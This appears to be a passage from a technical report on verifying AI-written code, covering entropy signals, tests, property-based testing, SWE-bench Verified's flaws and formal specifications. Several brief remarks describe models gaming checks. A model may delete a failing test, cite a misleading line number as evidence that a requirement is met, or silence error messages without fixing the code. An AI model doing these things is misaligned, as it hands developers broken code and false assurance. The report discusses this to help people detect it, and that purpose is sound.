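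Most of the models were small or old, and the problems were hard enough that a program with a missing import often had other faults. Current agents also get more than two further attempts. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often today's tools succeed, but where tests are weak, tools will probably still remove some messages without fixing the program.

The repair experiment by Miranda-Pena and colleagues shows the same gap. They gave o3-mini the failing programs and Pyright's output. On DS-1000, the share of Claude 3's programs that ran rose from 73.1% to 80.3%, but the share that were correct rose only from 42.7% to 44.3%. The share that ran and gave a wrong result therefore increased from 30.4% to 36.0%.

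Models that reason at length before answering make better use of feedback. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) compared two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini. The models had up to ten attempts, in Python and in Java, at the 32 problems they had failed most often. After each failure, the model received the error message, or the failing input with the expected and actual outputs. The reasoning models kept improving over several rounds, while the others often levelled off after one or two.

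Zhang and Kothari count an error as fixed if the next attempt passes more tests, even if it still fails some. This standard is much easier to meet than passing every test, so their rates aren't comparable with those of Nogueira and colleagues. By this measure, the models fixed 88% of compilation errors, about 34% of wrong answers and 20% of programs that ran too slowly. The published counts add up to a fix rate for wrong answers of 56% for the reasoning models and 27% for the other two. The rates for slow programs were much closer, at 23% and 18%.

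Some of the improvement might have occurred without feedback. The researchers selected problems that the models had failed on a single attempt, so the models would probably have solved some of them with more attempts. The study reports no comparison with ten fresh attempts.

The model also gets feedback only when a check fails. If the tests try only one refund of 20 euros, versions B, C and D produce no message, and the model has nothing to correct.

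### Using the model's own uncertainty

The probabilities that a model assigns while writing offer another clue, and using them requires no test or library data. If several tokens were nearly as probable as the one it chose, that point in the code may deserve a closer look. Entropy measures this spread. For one token position,

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum covers every possible next token and *p* is its probability. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses the natural logarithm. If one token has probability 0.97 and another 0.03, *H* = 0.0295 + 0.1052, or about 0.13 nats. With three tokens at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, *H* = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, or about 1.03 nats. In version A, a value that high might occur right after `payments.`, where `get_refund_status`, `refund_status` and `check_refund` would all be plausible.

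Averaging entropy over the whole program hides such a spike. If every token in a 200-token program has an entropy of 0.135, raising one of them to 1.03 increases the average only to 0.139.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) therefore averages only the five highest values. In the example, the spike raises this score from 0.135 to 0.31. The paper used AUROC to test how well such scores separate correct programs from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty program has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen3-14B, AUROC averaged 0.657 over four benchmarks with mean entropy and 0.728 with the five highest values. The score worked well on introductory contest problems (0.813) and poorly on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks (0.570).

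Combining entropy with two other signals worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.776 across five models. One signal measured how far ten plans for the same task agreed, and the other counted how many of the model's own tests its program passed. In the one setting where each signal was removed in turn, removing entropy lowered AUROC by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 13.1 points for the tests.

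Entropy can also help locate an error. *AdaDec* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared failed programs by a small DeepSeek model with correct solutions and marked the token where each one first went wrong, such as a `return` where the solution needed a loop. The median entropy was 1.26 nats at these 46 tokens and 0.03 at the other 2,889. 87% of the errors began at the start of a line. The researchers then had models pause at uncertain tokens and look ahead along several candidates before choosing one, which raised the share of problems solved by up to 20.9 percentage points. The models paused at about 7% of tokens on average.

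The medians differ greatly, but warning at every uncertain token would still produce many false alarms, because so few tokens are wrong. A threshold of 1.26 nats would catch 23 of the 46 errors, but if just 5% of the other tokens exceeded it, there would also be about 144 false alarms.

The first token of an invented passage is easier to detect than the later ones. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied ordinary text written by Llama 2 and Mistral models, in which annotators had marked the invented passages. Entropy gave an AUROC close to 0.8 for first tokens, though the results varied greatly from one response to the next. For later tokens the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5, since they follow from what the model has already written. Snel and Oh did not test code, but the same probably applies to it. Once a model has imported a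 package that doesn't exist, the calls to it may look entirely predictable.

A separate model can also learn to locate the faulty line. Jia, Sang and colleagues (*CoHalLo*, 2025) trained a detector to recognise code with hallucinations, then reconstructed a syntax tree from the detector's internal state. They compared this tree with the program's real one to estimate which parts of the code had influenced the detector's output, and ranked the lines accordingly. A faulty line came first in 42.5% of cases and was among the top five in 73.6%. This could save time in a long file, but would help less in a ten-line function, where the top five lines are half the code.

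These scores are all unreliable when the model is confidently wrong. For example, invented package names that recur in every run probably have low entropy. Omissions are even harder to detect this way because a missing line has no tokens to score.

### Comparing several programs for the same task

Running several programs written for the same task can reveal errors without a test that includes the expected output. If two programs give different outputs for the same input and only one output can be correct, at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, use this to derive a guaranteed minimum for the error rate.

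Let *E* be the probability that a randomly generated program gives the wrong output on a random input. Let *I*, which the paper calls incoherence, be the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on such an input. They can differ only if the first is wrong, the second is wrong or both are. The probability of this is at most *E* + *E*, so

*I* ≤ 2*E*, and therefore *E* ≥ *I*/2.

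If pairs of programs disagree 30% of the time, the error rate is at least 15%.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP. They generated ten programs per task and ran them on 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmarks' own test inputs. Among tasks for which a model had written a faulty program, the programs' outputs differed on at least one input in an average of 66% of HumanEval tasks and 69% of MBPP tasks. For GPT-4o, comparing two programs per task identified 33% of these tasks on HumanEval and 40% on MBPP, while comparing 50 identified about 82% and 81%.

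Any disagreement between the programs proves that at least one is wrong, so in that sense the method gives no false alarms. It doesn't show which one is wrong, so the program a developer plans to use may still be correct. The proof also assumes that each input has only one correct output. If a request doesn't specify whether clerks may refund part of an order, two reasonable programs can disagree without a bug in either, because the request left that question open.

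Agreement is much weaker evidence. On tasks where all ten programs agreed, the average error rate was still 5% on HumanEval and 19% on MBPP, compared with 11% and 30% over all tasks. Programs that share a fault give the same wrong output, as they did when ten programs misread a flawed description in the same way.

Omissions are a clear example of this. Suppose that 5% of the test inputs ask for a refund larger than what the customer paid, and that a share *q* of the generated programs don't limit refunds to the amount paid but are otherwise correct. The error rate is 0.05*q*. Two programs disagree only if the requested refund exceeds the limit and exactly one of them enforces it. The probability of this is 0.05 × 2*q*(1 − *q*).

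| Programs without the limit | Error rate | Disagreement | Guaranteed minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 95% | 4.75% | 0.48% | 0.24% |
| 100% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Once more than half of the programs lack the limit, disagreement falls as the error rate rises. If 95% of them lack it, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that all ten programs in a sample lack it. All ten would then refund 60 euros twice on a 100-euro order, and the comparison would find no difference.

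## Checks that reveal what is missing

Version C of the refund function, which omits the limit on total refunds, passes every test in which refunds stay below that limit. Teams often judge whether they have enough tests by coverage, the share of the code's lines or branches that run during testing. Coverage tools count only lines and branches that exist in the code, so they cannot report a missing branch as untested.

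### Full coverage of an incomplete function

Here is version C with a test:

```python
def refund(order, amount):
    payments.send_refund(order.id, amount)
    order.refunds.append(amount)

def test_refund():
    order = Order(id=1, paid=100)
    refund(order, 20)
    assert payments.sent == [20]
    assert order.refunds == [20]
```

In the test, `payments` is a simulated service that keeps a list of the amounts it sends. The test passes and runs both lines of the function's body, so a coverage tool reports 100%. Now suppose the function began with the missing check:

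```python
    if sum(order.refunds) + amount > order.paid:
        raise RefundError
```

The same test would run three of the four lines, because it never reaches `raise`, so coverage would drop to 75%. The complete function therefore has lower coverage than the one that omits a requirement.

Mutation testing is stricter than coverage, but it also works only on code that exists. A tool makes small changes to the code, such as deleting a line, and checks that at least one test fails after each change. Deleting either line of version C makes `test_refund` fail, so the test scores well even though version C is missing a check.

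Coverage is also a poor guide to faults in the lines that do exist. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for faulty programs. In both workflows they compared, the tests ran between 95% and 99% of the lines on average but detected at most about a quarter of the faults.

### A list with a test for each requirement

To find an omission, a check has to start from what the program should do. The simplest way is to number the requirements in the request and write down, for each one, the code that enforces it and the test that would fail without it. Engineers call this requirement tracing. For version C, the list looks like this:

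| Requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send the requested amount to the customer | `payments.send_refund` | `test_refund` |
| 2. Record every refund | `order.refunds.append` | `test_refund` |
| 3. Never refund more in total than the customer paid | None | None |

An empty row shows an omission. The list has to come from the request rather than the code, as with an AI reviewer's checklist.

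A test is better evidence than a line number, because a model could fill in the third row with the line number of a comment that mentions the limit, or of a check in one function when the administrator's screen also sends money. It helps to run each new test before writing the code that should satisfy it. If a test for the refund limit passes on version C, which lacks the limit, the test doesn't check for it.

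### Tests written before the code

A model that writes tests after writing the code tends to repeat the code's mistakes in the tests. To measure this, Konstantinou and colleagues collected wrong programs that five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had written for tasks from three Python benchmarks. They then asked for tests either in a fresh session, where the model saw only the task description, or later in the same conversation, after the faulty program. The tests from the fresh session detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests from the same conversation.

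The models seem to have relied on the code whenever they could see it. Showing them the faulty program along with the description lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. When they had the program, removing the description changed detection by only 1.9 points. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not make up the loss, even though self-checking nearly doubled the number of tests Claude Haiku 4.5 produced.

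The likely reason is that the later tests contained wrong expected outputs, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not check these directly. Tests written from the description alone detected the faulty behaviour more often than the others, even though they often triggered it less. A test that triggers a fault still misses it if the test lists the faulty output as correct. Both detection rates are lower than they would be for ordinary bugs, because the researchers kept the hardest fault to expose in each task.

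The tests that agents write often check very little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen and Peng, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs by six models and found that the agents' test files contained many more lines that print a value than lines that check one. Four of the models were also given prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files, and they solved a similar total number of tasks either way.

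Tests written by people can guide a model well. *TDFlow* (2025) describes a system of cooperating agents that succeeded on 94.3% of its tasks when people supplied the tests. Success means passing those tests, so the figure does not cover requirements that the tests left out. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may also ignore the tests it receives. A model that can edit the tests may remove one that fails, so a team should lock them before the model starts on the code.

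Tests written in a fresh session are not influenced by the code, but they can still reflect the model's own assumptions. Ten programs from one model can all contain the same misreading of a flawed description, so the model's tests may contain it too. For rules that depend on the shop's policy, someone who knows the policy should write the tests or at least read them.

### Testing a rule instead of examples

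An ordinary test checks one example. A property-based test states a rule that must always hold, and a tool generates many inputs to try to break it. For the refund function, the rule is that total refunds never exceed the amount paid. If a customer paid *P* and the amounts actually sent are *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ, then

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ *P*

must hold after every request. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, it could look like this:

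```python
@given(lists(integers(1, 100), max_size=5))
def test_total_refunds(amounts):
    payments.sent.clear()
    order = Order(id=1, paid=100)
    for amount in amounts:
        try:
            refund(order, amount)
        except RefundError:
            pass
        assert sum(payments.sent) <= order.paid
```

The test ignores `RefundError` because refusing a refund is a valid response. On version C, the sequence `[60, 60]` breaks the rule because the second request brings the total to 120 euros.

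The tool is likely to find such a sequence quickly. If it picked two whole refund amounts from 1 to 100 at random, their sum would exceed 100 in 50.5% of cases, and ten such pairs would all stay within the limit less than 0.1% of the time. But if the generator made only one refund per order, it would never produce a sequence that broke the rule, however long it ran.

The rule itself can also be incomplete. A function that rejects every refund never pays out too much, so it passes this test. The developer needs a second property requiring that a refund within the remaining amount goes through.

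Models can write useful tests of this kind. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran two model-based tools on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Forty-four duplicated recent reports by other people. Of the other 136, maintainers have confirmed 65 and fixed 23. The unconfirmed reports may be correct, but developers still have to spend time on them. These programs also have documentation from which a model can derive rules, whereas a new function may have only a short request.

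### Correct code that model-written tests reject

Tests written by a model can also be too strict and reject correct code. Chen and colleagues, whose work on answer keys showed how AI reviewers overlook missing items, also had models write test suites for HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests. They ran each suite on 1,560 correct and 904 wrong solutions. Suites by four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model rejected at least 94% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. As with AI reviewers, a high catch rate alone therefore doesn't show that a test suite is good.

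Many of the tests behind the false rejections contained wrong answers, though Chen and colleagues attribute the rejections to invented requirements. Of 164 suites from the 14-billion-parameter model that were examined more closely, 115 ran properly but rejected the benchmark's own solution because an expected output was wrong. Some suites did invent requirements, such as raising an exception for inputs the description never mentioned.

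A simple filter discards any test suite that rejects a program known to be correct. Across the models, this cut the rate of false rejection from between 58% and 92% to at most 5%, but only 5% to 39% of suites passed the filter.

Repairing the suites makes many more of them usable. Chen and colleagues ran the inputs from each suite through the known-correct program and replaced any wrong expected output with the program's output. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still caught 95% of wrong solutions, so the model had chosen good inputs but miscalculated the answers. Across four model families, the repair yielded 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites as the filter alone. When a different family of models had written the programs, the repaired suites rejected more of the correct ones, between 7.5% and 16% for the three test-writing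 models compared.

Newer models have the same problem, and letting them reason helps only some of them. On 80 of the problems, Claude Opus 4.8's test suites accepted 49% of correct solutions without reasoning and 79% with it. GPT-5.1's accepted 39% without reasoning and 32% with it, a difference within the margin of error.

Both remedies need a program that is already correct, and for new code that is often the program the developer is trying to get. They suit a rewrite or a translation, where the old version still works. If the shop instead used the incomplete version C as its reference, a test expecting a `RefundError` on the second 60-euro refund would look faulty, and the filter would discard the suite that had found the omission.

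### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Faulty tests have also undermined SWE-bench Verified, one of the main measures of coding ability, which several of the studies described above used. The benchmark's hidden tests come from the developers' own fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to flawed tests and leaked answers.

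OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. One task asked for type hints in a diagram tool, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a working solution with another function name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three problems.

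About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%) are flawed. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

A model could still pass some of the flawed tests if it had seen the original fix in training. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce fixes or details of the task text from memory for some tasks. In one case, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task didn't clearly specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled the name from the project's release notes. A higher score could therefore reflect better recall of the project's history rather than better programming.

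This affects how far other results on the benchmark can be trusted. Chen and Peng found similar totals whether or not the agent was encouraged to write tests. This may be partly because some tasks reject good solutions, however carefully the agent has tested them.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification can cover every input, whereas tests cover only some. Someone first writes a specification in a mathematical language, with a precondition that defines the valid inputs and a postcondition that states what must be true when the function finishes. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a tool such as Dafny, Lean or Verus (for Rust code) checks the proof.

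A proof says nothing about requirements that the specification leaves out. Suppose the postcondition for the refund function is:

> The recorded total rises by the requested amount.

Version C satisfies this for every order and every amount, so a verifier can accept it. The omission has moved from the code to the specification. A complete postcondition would be:

> The recorded total rises by the requested amount if the new total is no more than the customer paid, and otherwise stays the same.

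Version C cannot be proved to meet this specification, because the second 60-euro refund violates it. Even a valid proof depends on assumptions about anything outside the program, such as the payment service paying only once per refund.

Until recently, writing the proofs was the main obstacle. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust. With one attempt per task, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the description for 97.5% of problems, a correct specification for 57.2% and an acceptable proof for 13.8%. It produced all three together for only 6.8%.

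Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, translated the benchmark's programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes each. Unlike the models in the first study, it could run the checker and revise its proofs. In a separate run with the benchmark's original kind of proof and up to ten attempts, it solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs.

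These programs were short and already correct, and experts had written or checked the specifications. Results are weaker when a model has to supply the specification too. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), only 31.4% of 2,727 model-written C functions passed verification, though the models were older. Serbanuta and colleagues leave open how well their results carry over to commercial code that has no existing specifications.

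### When the specification is incomplete

A high verification rate can hide specifications that require almost nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 on the HumanEval problems to reproduce an earlier method in which a model writes programs in Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so it had checked properties such as whether the program finishes, but not whether its result is right. The method's example prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was probably copying the example. About 93% of the programs passed the benchmark's basic tests anyway, but verification added little evidence beyond those tests.

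Requiring a postcondition does not solve the problem. In a second system by Vempaty and colleagues, every verified component had to refer to a separately written specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. A weak specification is one possible cause. If the task is to return the largest number in a list but the specification requires only a result of zero or more, a program that always returns 0 passes verification. Errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some of the failures.

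People make these mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 verification problems with specifications written by people, and found arguable errors in the specifications of 80 problems. The benchmark's creators accepted every finding. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of these errors, and each of the audit's three AI agents proved programs against 24 to 34 of the flawed specifications. Specifications written by Claude Opus 4.6 contained far fewer errors, most of which were missing constraints.

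One way to look for missing constraints is to turn the postcondition into a program and give it wrong results. A postcondition that accepts a wrong result is incomplete. Xie and colleagues created wrong results mostly by introducing faults into correct programs, and found 60 incomplete postconditions this way while building their benchmark. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted the positions −9 and −8.

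The same check would work on the refund function if somebody supplied a total of 120 euros on a 100-euro order as an example of a wrong result. But a tool that had only version C would treat 120 euros as correct.

Running specifications on examples also finds errors that AI judges miss. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems, then tested the specifications on the contest test cases, including inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed for 77.8% of the problems. A model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that these tests caught.

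Another check is whether the specification allows more than one result for the same input. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives the example of a sorting function whose specification requires only that the output be as long as the input, which also allows a list sorted in the wrong order. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a tool that uses a verifier to find such gaps, but the tool compares a specification with what the existing function does. Version C's incomplete postcondition allows exactly one total for each order and amount, so it would pass.

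The precondition needs checking too. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) shows that a specification can have a perfect score for its postcondition while its precondition excludes every input the task requires. In the refund example, the precondition might require that the order has no earlier refunds and the amount is no more than the customer paid. Version C would then meet even the complete postcondition, because the specification rules out the second refund.

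Expert review finds errors that automatic checks miss. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 300 problems whose specifications had passed both tests and AI judges. They found errors in 21, and trying to prove the programs correct revealed one more. Each specification had two versions of its postcondition, one for proofs and one that a computer could run, and a proof that the two agreed. In nine problems, both versions contained the same misunderstanding.

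### What each method costs

The cost of these methods lies mostly in deciding what the program should do, and the running costs are small by comparison.

| Method | What it costs | What it can miss | When it is worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement list | A few minutes per requirement | Rules that nobody listed | For almost any request with several requirements |
| Tests written first | One extra model session, or a person's time | Cases that nobody tried | For code that a team will keep |
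| Property-based tests | Time to choose the rules and write a generator | Missing rules and inputs that the generator cannot make | For money, permissions and stored data |
| Filtering or repairing model-written tests | A program known to be correct | Faults in that program | For rewrites and translations |
| Formal verification | A careful specification and its review, plus about a dollar per proof for short programs | Anything outside the specification | For small, critical components |

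The first two methods take so little effort that a team can use them routinely, after even easier checks such as type checking. The list also helps with the other methods, because each item on it can become a test, a property or part of a specification.

Whether to use a more expensive method depends on the loss it is likely to prevent. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the refund function lacks its limit and that no other check will detect this. If the omission would cost the shop 10,000 euros, the expected loss is 300 euros, so an hour spent on a property-based test, at 80 euros, is worthwhile. If the same omission were in an internal script and would cost 500 euros, the expected loss would be 15 euros, less than the cost of the test.

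A proof is worth its cost only if the faults that remain after testing would cost more. If the property-based test cuts the chance of a missing limit from 3% to 0.1%, the remaining expected loss is 10 euros, far less than the price of a day's work on a formal specification. The calculation changes for code that handles millions of payments, or that attackers will probe for inputs the tests never tried.
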